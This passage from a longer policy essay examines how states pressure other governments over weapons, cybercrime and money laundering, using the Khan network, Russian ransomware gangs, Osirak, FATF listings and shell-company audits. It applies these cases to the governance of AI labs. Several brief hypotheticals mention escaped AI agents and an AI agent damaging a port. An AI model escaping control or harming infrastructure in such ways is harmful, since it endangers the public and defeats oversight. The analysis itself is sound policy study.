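Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the state laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and many Pakistanis revered him as the father of the bomb. From the late 1980s he also sold nuclear know-how abroad. The Washington Times (2004) put his earnings in the millions of dollars, much of it moved through accounts in the Middle East.

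The evidence became overwhelming in 2003. In October, American and European authorities diverted a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts from the network to Libya. In December, Libya agreed to give up its weapons program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had also reported finding Pakistani technology in Iran and Libya. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Musharraf pardons nuclear scientist in weapons probe*, these findings led Pakistan to open an inquiry in November.

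On February 4, 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television to helping Iran, Libya and North Korea. PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004) quotes him saying there was "never ever any kind of authorization" from the government. He said this in English, presumably for foreign listeners as much as for Pakistanis. The next day General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president and army chief, pardoned him. The Washington Times reported that the pardon covered only the charges made so far, and Khan stayed under house arrest.

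Few outsiders believed Khan had acted alone. China Daily (2004) reported that Western diplomats and Pakistani commentators had told reporters the army, which controlled the arsenal, was using him as a scapegoat. A New York Times editorial, quoted in Dawn, said that everyone involved knew Khan was reading from a script, and described the Bush administration's reaction as "grateful acceptance".

The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* quotes Musharraf as saying that he first heard suspicions about Khan in February 2000 but that Washington gave him no evidence until October 2003. The State Department's spokesman answered that the two governments had been discussing proliferation for much longer than that. Even by Musharraf's account, Pakistan had nearly four years to investigate the head of its own laboratory, whereas the Geneva tribunal found Britain at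 fault over the Alabama when Britain had delayed for five weeks.

The United States did not apply any such standard. The State Department called the pardon Pakistan's internal matter, as Rediff's *US supports A Q Khan pardon* (2004) reported, and Washington said it valued Musharraf's assurances. It had strong reasons not to challenge Pakistan's account. It needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Musharraf had survived two assassination attempts in December, and any successor would have inherited Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A public trial might have set off a confrontation with Islamist hard-liners and embarrassed senior officers. According to Newsline (2004), a Pakistani magazine, the pardon had helped calm protests. In March 2004, six weeks after the confession, the United States announced it would make Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally".

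Washington got what it most wanted, because the network stopped trading and Libya disarmed, but it gave up information. Pakistan never let American or IAEA investigators question Khan in person, but passed on their questions and returned his answers. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, had called Khan the tip of an iceberg, and only Pakistan's government, which had the most to hide, could investigate further. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said that officials had handed it to him to read. A Pakistani court ended his house arrest the next year.

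A government can deny responsibility for a laboratory it owns, as Pakistan did by blaming the laboratory's director. A government that had nationalized an AI lab could likewise claim that the lab's chief scientist had secretly trained a forbidden model. Whether the accuser accepted this would depend less on how convincing it was than on what else the accuser needed from that government at the time.

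A disowned AI project would also be harder to clean up than a nuclear one. Libya's centrifuges were physical objects, and the United States flew many of them to Tennessee. If a lab's director had sold copies of a model, the buyers could hand over one copy and keep another. A state pressuring the lab's government would then have almost no way to track down the remaining copies if it gave up the right to question the seller.

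### Who answers for a leaked weapon?

The Khan affair sharpened an American debate about punishing governments for nuclear material that reaches terrorists. The case for holding governments responsible starts from the fact that terrorists cannot make the material themselves. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* says they can get a weapon only through a state's deliberate act or negligence. At the time, it counted nine states with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks.

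Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated with North Korea for the Clinton administration, concluded most harshly that the United States should threaten retaliation against any state that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon or let one leak. In *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, Gallucci (2006) called this "expanded deterrence". He argued that threats would not stop terrorists who wanted a catastrophe, and that preventive war against them was risky and often impractical. His proposal is close to strict responsibility, since it covers accidents as well as deliberate transfers.

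American policy moved partway toward his position. In October 2006, President Bush said he would hold North Korea accountable for any transfer. In May 2007, Senator Joe Biden wanted to extend this to any country "willfully neglecting" its duty to guard its weapons, a fault-based test. In February 2008, Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, dropped the reference to neglect and promised to hold fully accountable any state that supported or enabled terrorists' efforts to get such weapons.

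Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, thought it a mistake to threaten nuclear states other than North Korea with punishment if terrorists used their stolen material. Russia and Pakistan both had violent enemies at home, so the fear of a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad already gave them a stronger reason to guard their weapons than the fear of American retaliation. A military threat against Russia was also not believable, and economic threats were weak. The threat would also do harm, because a government that feared punishment would keep foreign experts out of its storage sites, where they might learn things that could help trace stolen material back to it.

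Levi's most important objection concerns the hours after a bomb is stolen. The government can search alone, or it can warn others and get their help, but a warning identifies it as the source if the bomb explodes. Suppose, for illustration, that retaliation would do the government 100 units of harm, and that the bomb will go off abroad with probability 0.5 if the government searches alone and 0.2 if others help. If investigators could trace an unreported bomb 30% of the time, silence has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, while a warning has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. In this example, the government would keep quiet to reduce its own expected loss, even though that makes an explosion two and a half times as likely.

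If investigators could trace the bomb 70% of the time, silence would have an expected loss of 35 and the government would report. It would switch from silence to reporting once the chance of tracing passed 40%. This is roughly why Levi treats North Korea differently. Years of IAEA inspections had given the United States a good record of North Korean material, so Pyongyang had little to gain by hiding that some was missing. Levi also thought North Korea's leaders were the only ones who might sell a weapon on purpose.

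For North Korea, Levi recommends something like the strict rule. He thinks the United States should threaten to retaliate whether or not the leadership had approved the transfer, because it could almost never prove approval, and a threat that depended on proof would leave a large loophole. He would limit the response to conventional strikes on military and industrial targets, because a regime that expected to be overthrown anyway would have no reason to help find a second bomb.

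He would promise every other government that it will suffer no consequences for reporting a theft, and would ask allies to promise the same, since Russia might stay silent for fear of France. This goes further than the reduced penalty for confession in Kaplow and Shavell's model. Governments would still be answerable for their everyday security. The United States could, for example, make arms sales to Pakistan or nuclear technology sales to Russia depend on that security. Because this pressure comes before anything has gone missing, it gives governments no reason to hide a loss.

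Many officials also feared that a hostile state would deliberately give terrorists a bomb and stay anonymous. To test whether anonymity was likely, Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, counted how often investigators had identified the group responsible for terrorist incidents over a decade. According to the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, investigators had identified the group behind 73% of high-casualty attacks, and behind 97% of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

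Lieber and Press argue that the second step, tracing the group to its sponsor, involves few suspects because few states sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They conclude that giving a bomb to terrorists would be about as suicidal as launching it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* reports their advice that officials talk less about the danger and more about their ability to find whoever was responsible.

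The first step is better supported than the second, which has no comparable count behind it. The incidents counted for the first step were conventional attacks, but a nuclear one would presumably bring a far larger investigation. Neither step helps with theft, and for that reason the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) argues against the more comforting reading of the study. Investigators could identify the country a bomb came from and still not know who let it go. In the Khan case, nobody disputed which country the centrifuge technology came from, but nobody outside Pakistan could settle who had approved the sales.

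Only a handful of labs can build a frontier AI model, so an attack that needed one would have few possible sources. That short list stops being useful once a model is stolen or its developer publishes it, because anyone could then have run it. A lab still has its model after a theft, so its government may not know about the loss. If the government does know, it will be more tempted to stay silent than governments were in the nuclear case.

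Levi's promise of no punishment therefore works fairly well for stolen models and escaped agents, since a warning within hours could let other countries protect their networks. It works less well when a state takes risks deliberately. A state gains nothing by losing a bomb, and its own fear of terrorists gives it enough reason to be careful. But a state whose lab cuts corners might win a race, and Tan's model suggests that fear of a shared catastrophe will not stop the state from taking that risk.

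### Russia and the ransomware gangs

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel line after a gang called DarkSide broke into the company's computers and used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company paid about $4.4 million. The line, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, stayed closed for five days, and thousands of filling stations ran dry.

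DarkSide rented its software to other criminals for a share of the ransom. Like many Russian-speaking gangs, it avoided victims in Russia and neighboring countries, and its software checked a computer's language settings before locking anything. Russian police therefore received few complaints from home and had little reason to investigate.

On May 10, President Biden said that American intelligence had no evidence of Russian government involvement, but that the criminals and their software were in Russia, and that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this". He was applying a fault-based rule. A government that disowns an attack usually has to insist that it did not order it. Biden conceded that point and asked whether Russia would act against criminals on its territory.

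Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on June 16 and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. Putin denied that Russia was a main source of cyberattacks, but the two agreed that their experts would talk. Little more than two weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked through the software company Kaseya and reached as many as 1,500 businesses. After telephoning Putin on July 9, Biden said the United States expected Russia to act when given enough information about who was responsible, even if the state had not sponsored the attack. He said there would be consequences if it didn't.

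REvil's websites went offline four days after that call, and nobody has established why. They came back in September, and the FBI's deputy director said he saw no sign of a Russian crackdown. The United States and its partners then took more action themselves. They broke into REvil's servers and forced it offline in October, and in November the Justice Department announced that Poland had arrested a Ukrainian accused of the Kaseya attack.

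On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses belonging to 14 suspected members of REvil. It said it had acted at the request of the United States. It seized 426 million rubles, foreign currency and 20 expensive cars. An American official said one of the men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

US pressure appeared to have worked. The US government had demanded action and supplied names through a private channel, and arrests followed. The FSB said it had acted because of the American request, a reason governments rarely give.

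The timing suggests another explanation, that Russia made the arrests to show Washington what cooperation could bring and what it stood to lose. Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and a week of talks with the United States and its allies had ended without agreement the day before the arrests. Russia also gave up little by making them, because foreign agencies had already wrecked the gang. If American threats had prompted the arrests, Russia would probably have acted sooner and against more than one gang.

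Later events support the same conclusion. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, and in April a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the channel on cybercrime. Russia does not extradite its citizens. Its courts tried eight of the men, largely over stolen payment-card data. Four received sentences of four and a half to six years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025, but the court released them for time already served. Worldwide ransom payments passed $1 billion in 2023, then a record, according to the analysis company Chainalysis.

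The arrests are weak evidence that pressure changed Russian policy, though pressure probably helped decide which gang Russia gave up. They are much better evidence that Russia was able to find ransomware gangs. After January 2022 Moscow could not easily claim otherwise, and a government applying a fault-based rule could hold Russia's later inaction against it.

Something similar could happen with companies or criminals who use AI agents to attack foreign networks but not domestic ones. Their host government might not direct the attacks or object to them. A state pressuring that government could copy the American method of handing over names and evidence, which makes it harder to plead ignorance. But any other dispute between the two countries could disrupt this kind of cooperation, and a crisis over Taiwan could end it as quickly as the invasion of Ukraine did.

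### Why the accuser lets a denial stand

In these cases, whether the denial was true seems to have mattered less than what else the accuser could do. American officials leaked the Rabta story because shaming an ally was easy and likely to work. They could not do the same with Pakistan, because they feared its collapse more than its exports. With Russia, Biden gave up the claim that the state had directed the attack before anyone had to refute it, and so avoided accusing a nuclear power of attacking American infrastructure.

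That concession can be useful, because a government that would never admit to ordering an attack may be willing to arrest people it can call common criminals. But that government also learns how much it can tolerate without being treated as the attacker, and the pressuring state has to keep defending its own networks in the meantime.

This kind of bargain works for incidents that are over. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese lab damages an American port. Beijing can say it knew nothing, punish the engineers and tighten the rules, and Washington can accept this without caring much whether Beijing really knew nothing. The bargain doesn't work for a lab that appears close to superintelligence, because the complaint is about what the lab will do soon. Denying knowledge gives the pressuring state nothing it wants, and may make things worse by suggesting that no government controls the project.

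### Iraq after the Osirak strike

Governments that expect a denial to fail can try to hide a program so that they never have to deny it. The most closely studied example is Iraq's nuclear program after Israel bombed it in 1981. The program was state-run throughout, so it is evidence about concealment, and about whether sabotage causes it, but not about how governments treat private firms.

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. France had refused Iraq's request for a model better suited to making plutonium for bombs. Israel still believed the reactor was meant for weapons, and it escalated in steps very like those in MAIM's escalation ladder. Reiter's 2005 article *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* describes how Israeli agents filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers. In April 1979 Israeli agents blew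 up reactor parts at a French factory, and they may have killed three engineers working for Iraq. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had ever operated.

Estimates of how dangerous the Iraqi reactor had been varied widely. The CIA estimated that it could make 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, Iraqi scientists about 2, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, so Iraq could have had enough in under eight months by the Israeli estimate or in five years by the CIA's, assuming nobody noticed. Estimates differed this much for a single declared reactor with foreign technicians inside it, which suggests that a rival's algorithms would also be hard to assess.

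The technicians would probably have noticed if Iraq had diverted plutonium. Reiter reports that diverting enough for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, with French staff on site every day and IAEA inspectors visiting regularly. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021), a French official told American diplomats in July 1980 that France had secretly altered the uranium chemically to make it useless for weapons. He called the secrecy a dilemma. France could not use the safeguard to reassure Iraq's neighbors while keeping it secret.

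Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the strike set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The study, as quoted by USC Dornsife, calls the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized". Three months after the strike, Saddam Hussein brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had jailed in 1979 or 1980, and told him to secretly build a deterrent against Israel. Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. There is little doubt that it grew, but these figures are rounded and some insiders' accounts of the period are unreliable. Khidhir Hamza, one of the best-known Iraqi witnesses, was later accused of exaggerating his role.

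Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that leaving would reveal his intentions and that Iraq could learn to deceive the inspectors from inside. IAEA officials kept confirming that Osirak was in ruins, while the real work happened at sites they never visited. The Soviet KGB taught Iraq to disperse its buildings, mask their heat from satellites, and fit walls that would blow out in an explosion, leaving the frame standing for quick repair.

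Defenders of the strike answer that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that this matters most. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the strike delayed Iraq's program by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the White House's national security staff, argued that a modest delay was enough, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program for good. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* calls the raid a success by Israel's stated aims, since it destroyed the reactor and anything attached to it. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense the best argued. Tamsett holds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too hard.

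There is some truth in this, as Braut-Hegghammer also finds that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A page from her later book, published by The Page 99 Test (2016), describes Jafar nervously reporting in April 1987 that the program would miss the deadline promised to Saddam two years earlier, because its main enrichment method was still unreliable. Secrecy itself slowed the work, according to a summary of her article by Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*.

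Reiter replies that the comparison should be with what Osirak would have produced, which was probably very little before France cut off the fuel. He adds that Iraq had not solved the bomb's design by 1991, a problem it would have had with either material. The Arms Control Association points to other causes of delay, such as the arrests of senior scientists and the drain of the war with Iran. However, Iraq had one working centrifuge by August 1990 and plans for a thousand, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994.

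The strike could have made a bomb technically harder to build and also made Saddam far more determined to build one, so the two camps disagree less than they appear to. Neither camp can show whether he would have started a serious program without the strike, perhaps during the war with Iran. Israel's gamble turned out well partly because Saddam invaded Kuwait before his scientists had finished, which no planner in 1981 could have counted on.

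*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear industry is. A state with almost no nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding is not worth the trouble. One that is partway there might rebuild or give up. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and an attack gives its leaders a reason to stop hesitating. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, with only three clear cases to draw on. If it also applies to AI, sabotage between the leading powers is less likely to work, because the United States and China both have the engineers and the knowledge to start again.

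Iraq may be a poor guide to how well a government could hide AI work, because a large training run would be harder to conceal than Jafar's workshops were. Smaller projects and work on algorithms might be no harder to conceal than the workshops.

The lesson from Osirak that applies best to AI is that attacking a site open to foreigners can lead a government to hide its work. Foreigners were at Osirak every day before Israel bombed it in June 1981. Afterward, Iraq's weapons program had no foreign observers, and the outside world thought the danger had passed. A government that opens an AI lab to inspectors, as proposed under MAIM, and then sees it sabotaged will probably not open the next one, and other governments that see this happen may refuse inspectors too.

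## Comparative and experimental studies of pressure on governments

Iraq, Pakistan and Russia each had their own reasons for what they did, so none of them can show how governments usually respond to pressure. Researchers have come closer to showing this by comparing many governments that faced the same demand. Most of this evidence concerns money laundering, where an international body presses almost every country to control private firms. A smaller number of studies examine Israel's attempts to make its neighbors suppress armed groups.

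### Financial blacklisting

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its members added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The FATF writes standards for how governments should supervise banks and other firms, and teams of experts check whether each country meets them. Countries with too many failing grades get time to improve, and since 2010 the FATF has publicly listed those that make too little progress. Most go on the "grey list" of countries that have promised reforms and are monitored more closely. The worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, go on a black list. The standards are not legally binding, and the FATF does not tell banks to stop dealing with grey-listed countries.

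Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, examined whether blacklisting countries pushed their governments to criminalize terrorist financing. Fewer than 10 countries had such laws in 2001. About 20 had strong ones in 2009, and more than 100 did in 2015. In a talk on *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a later book on the same subject, Morse said that listed countries were eight times more likely than unlisted ones to adopt a strong law. Within five years, almost every listed country had one, compared with about a quarter of the others.

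It is hard to tell how much listing contributed to this gap, because the FATF does not choose countries at random. In 2009, none of the countries it later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed, so the listed countries had more to fix. The FATF also tells each listed government what it must do to get off the list, and passing the law that Morse counts may be one of the requirements. Still, the countries with the worst records probably would not have overtaken the rest without some pressure. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

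Much of that pressure comes from private banks. A bank has little commercial reason to care whether a foreign customer is a criminal, but regulators at home fine it for failing to check, and such fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. Regulators expect closer checks on riskier customers but don't say exactly who is risky, so banks use the customer's country as a guide and rely on the FATF's list. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks pull out. The country's own banks then lobby their government for stricter rules. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, notes that Morse traced this lobbying in Thailand and the Philippines. In the Philippines, firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates of reform. Governments complied fastest in countries where cross-border banking mattered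 most.

Under market pressure, a listed government has nobody obvious to retaliate against, whereas a host government openly threatened by another state can answer with a threat of its own. Zerden explains that a listed government cannot lobby the FATF to call off the banks, because the banks are acting on their own.

### How much money moves?

The evidence that listing reduces financial flows is weaker than the evidence for its effect on laws. Morse originally estimated that listing cut foreign bank lending to a country by about 14%, but because of gaps in the data, that calculation included only 10 of the 47 listed countries. With all 47 included, along with 88 countries that the FATF never listed, the estimated fall is under 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tests on foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and World Bank aid do not find reliable harm either. Large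 banks already screen customers against dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed files on individual clients, so a grey listing may add little to what they know.

A newer analysis, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), does find that grey-listing reduces financial inflows. It covers 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point. It compares financial flows in the quarters around each listing with the flows otherwise expected, and also tests for a sudden break when the FATF published its decision. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, while the effect on outflows was smaller and less certain. The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

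An earlier paper, *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* by Collin, Cook and Soramäki, used records from SWIFT, the messaging network that connects banks. It found that grey-listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, but found little sign of an effect on trade.

Listing probably does some harm to poorer, open economies, though estimates of the harm depend heavily on which countries and method a researcher chooses. Governments changed their laws much more consistently than banks moved their money. The governments seem to have acted on the losses they expected, which is enough for deterrence. But the threat could stop working if a few governments ignored it and suffered no harm.

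It is also unclear whether the laws reduced terrorism. Morse said that countries that adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks, but that this is a correlation. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) reports preliminary doctoral research in which terrorism was still increasing three years after a country's listing. The reforms may still be useful, since the FATF may list countries where terrorism is already getting worse. A state putting pressure on another government can't assume from the number of new laws that the danger has fallen.

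### Who could play the banks' part in AI?

Chip supply is probably AI's closest equivalent to cross-border banking, because a frontier lab needs huge numbers of advanced chips and only a few companies can provide them. Cloud companies could play a similar role for labs that rent their computing, and investors could do so for labs that need outside money to build data centers.

If an international body inspected how governments supervise AI labs and published a list of countries whose supervision fell short, chipmakers might fill orders from those countries last. Cloud companies might ask customers there more questions, and lenders might charge them more. Labs in a listed country would then have a reason to ask their government for stricter supervision, as the bankers did in Thailand.

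The suppliers would need a reason to take part. Banks pay attention to the FATF because their own regulators punish carelessness, so governments would first have to hold chipmakers and cloud companies responsible for selling to unsupervised labs. A bank also gives up little by dropping a small, risky country, but a chipmaker that turned away a frontier lab would lose one of its best customers, and an investor would lose a share in a company that might become enormously valuable.

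The small number of chip suppliers creates another difficulty. If one or two of them stopped deliveries, the host government would assume that the suppliers' home government had ordered it, and would know whom to retaliate against. There is no such obvious target when thousands of banks each become a little more cautious. Investors are more like banks in this respect because there are more of them, but they also have the most to gain from a lab's success.

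This kind of pressure works only on a country that depends on foreign suppliers. A lab in France or the United Arab Emirates would be exposed to it. American labs can buy chips from American companies, although those companies rely on Taiwan's factories. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it has less to threaten China with and more to offer. Offering to lift the restrictions might work the way removal from the grey list does. But Lagarda and Verastegui found that recovery was only partial, and a government that expects its suppliers to stay away even after it reforms has less reason to reform.

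### Asking for anonymous companies

Counting laws does not show whether anyone obeys them. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested compliance by posing as customers of corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients. A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account and own property, so a criminal can hide behind one if nobody records who controls it. The FATF's standards require that the authorities be able to identify the real owner, which in practice depends on these providers asking for proof of identity.

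The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email asked about the price of a company and the identity documents the provider would need. Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none.

About half of the emails to the main international sample, and 77% of those to a separate American sample, got no answer. Most of the firms that never replied were probably not screening anyone. To check whether silence was a discreet way of turning away suspicious customers, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless note asking whether they were still in business, and more than 90% of those that had never replied ignored that too.

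Providers in rich countries did worst. A customer would have had to approach about 8 providers in developed countries to be offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified identity documents. Providers in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada, which are among the most likely to sell to foreigners, were especially lax. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, analyzed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found less compliance in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, than in developing countries. If poor countries can enforce the rule, enforcement can't be very expensive, which suggests that rich governments could enforce it but have chosen not to.

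Findley and colleagues also randomly varied the emails to see what changed a provider's behavior. The table gives the share of all emails, including unanswered ones, that led to an offer with no identity check.

| What the email added | International sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a consultant from a low-risk country) | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| A mention of the FATF's identity rule | 9.0% | 9.8% |
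| A mention of penalties (from the FATF abroad, from the tax agency in the US) | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| An offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | Not tried |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 5.7% |

Telling providers about the FATF's rule made no measurable difference, so ignorance of it was not the main problem. Offering extra money reduced the share that demanded certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%. Mentioning possible FATF penalties had no reliable effect. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency that could actually pursue them, did affect American providers, but mainly by making them less likely to reply. Among the American firms that replied, 41% offered an anonymous company in response to the basic email, compared with 38% when the email mentioned the IRS.

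The experiment covered only providers that the researchers could find through Google, because no complete register exists. They also never completed a purchase, and a few firms might have asked for documents before finishing the sale. But neither limitation easily explains why tax havens, which are under constant suspicion, did so much better than the United States and Britain.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after governments had spent a decade tightening their rules. The share of emails that led to an offer with no identity check rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%, and the share of fully compliant answers fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two pools of firms differed, so the apparent decline may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement. Many governments' reforms in this period required owners to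 declare themselves on a public register. Britain did not require proof, and its register came to include a false entry for a "Mr. Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven".

The same researchers compared the first round with an index of each country's laws in 2010. Differences in the laws accounted for about 17% of the differences in what providers did, so laws matter but are a poor guide to practice. The most important exception was the United States, where providers did far worse than the laws suggested. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) finds that differences in compliance with money-laundering rules are mainly due to wealth and size, probably because a compliance system is expensive to build. A rich country can evidently have a good system overall and still leave one of its industries alone.

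A pressuring state could use this method to check whether a host government is faking its diligence. Its agents could pose as customers and test whether a lab sells computing to buyers it has not identified, or whether a released model will help someone break into a network. These tests would be cheap and would not need the host's permission. They would not reveal research that a lab keeps private, so they could support an agreement on misuse much better than one on superintelligence.

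### Strong and weak hosts

Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili studied a more violent form of the same problem, which they call "triadic coercion", in which a state uses threats or military strikes to make another state act against an armed group that the second state shelters or helps. Their main evidence is Israel's long record of doing this, which Richard English (2019) calls a useful laboratory in his review of *Triadic Coercion*. Atzili writes in *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*, published by Political Violence at Glance, that Israel targeted Egypt and Jordan in the 1950s over Palestinian infiltrators and Syria in the 1960s over cross-border raids by Fatah. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, it targeted the Palestinian Authority to force a crackdown on Hamas and Islamic Jihad.

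Pearlman and Atzili find that such pressure works only on strong regimes. As they explain in Jadaliyya, a government needs enough cohesion to decide that stopping the group is in the national interest, the institutions to stop it, and enough authority at home to survive an unpopular policy. A weak government lacks these however frightened it is, so greater military power doesn't help the state applying the pressure.

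A variation on the earlier worked example shows why. There, regulation cut the chance of a forbidden project from 0.5 to 0.1, and at a penalty of 200 it improved the host's payoff from −40 to −14. Suppose a weak government could cut the chance only to 0.4. Regulating would then yield 0.4 × (40 − 0.6 × 200) − 6 = −38, slightly better than the −40 from doing nothing. If the punishment also damaged its ministries so badly that it could cut the chance only to 0.45, regulating would yield −42, and the government would do better not to regulate. Pressure on a weak host can therefore backfire by damaging its ability to do what the pressuring state wants.

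South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* applies the argument to India's dealings with Pakistan and with tiny Bhutan, and again finds that the strength of the host regime, which is distinct from the country's size, matters. Pearlman and Atzili call for a fuller study of India before anyone treats their finding as confirmed there. Their central cases all involve the same coercing state, and it is easier to call a regime strong after it has acted than to predict which regimes will act.

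Lebanon in the 1990s could not rein in Hezbollah, but some governments want their armed groups or hackers to succeed. *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (Canfil, 2022) argues that fighting through such proxies in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile. Governments use proxies mainly because they can deny involvement. Under strict responsibility, denial is no defense, so a government might as well use its own hackers, whom it can control better. The same reasoning applies to AI labs. A government that expects to suffer for whatever its labs do gains less from leaving them independent, and may decide to take them over.

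### Do the findings apply to the United States and China?

Morse and Findley studied the same international regime, and together their results suggest that outside pressure changes laws more easily than it changes what firms do. They also agree with Pearlman and Atzili that it matters whether someone inside the country can act. Local bankers persuaded governments to legislate, the IRS got a reaction from American firms that the FATF did not get from foreign ones, and only strong regimes controlled armed groups.

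By that standard, the United States and China should be good targets for pressure, because both governments can find a frontier lab, inspect it and shut it down. The difficulty with a strong state is persuading it to act. The American government could have found the shell-company sellers in Delaware, but for years it left them alone while promoting the international rule that the sellers were breaking.

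By June 2025 the FATF had listed 87 countries, but never the United States or China. Those listed include some countries with influence, such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and, by Morse's count, at least eighteen American allies. The harm that Lagarda and Verastegui measured fell mainly on developing economies, which need foreign banks much more than foreign banks need them. Nobody knows how a listing would affect an economy whose currency and banks the rest of the world depends on, and many banks might decide that the list was wrong.

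Israel was also usually stronger than the governments it pressured, or could at least hurt them more than they could hurt it. When one nuclear power pressures another, the strength that lets the host government control a lab also lets it retaliate, and Pearlman and Atzili's cases can't separate these two effects of strength.

*Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* includes a closer parallel, in which the Soviet Union made the United States restrain Israel in 1973. Near the end of the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army, and Moscow threatened to send troops. Washington publicly defied the threat by putting its own forces on a higher nuclear alert, but it also did much of what Moscow demanded by pressing Israel to let supplies reach the army. But Washington had its own reasons for wanting the fighting to stop and, like Britain over the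 rams, did not have to give up any of its own power.

The studies are a better guide to how smaller countries would behave. A Gulf state that hosts data centers, or a European government with one promising lab, depends on foreign chips and capital much as the Philippines depends on foreign banks. Lobbying is the part of Morse's account most likely to apply to Washington and Beijing. If foreign customers began to avoid American AI services because nobody credible supervised the labs, the companies losing those sales would complain to Washington themselves.

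## China's response to American accusations against its AI companies

Neither the United States nor China needs foreign goodwill as badly as a grey-listed country does, so the best evidence about them is how each behaves when the other accuses its AI companies. The closest case so far is the 2026 dispute over distillation, in which the United States accused Chinese labs of training their models on the outputs of American models. This made the United States the pressuring state and China the host government.

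AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents, notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. Distillation suits developers who are short of chips, because they can ask an expensive model a hard question once and reuse the answer many times. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so the American complaint is about both the technique and how Chinese labs obtained the outputs.

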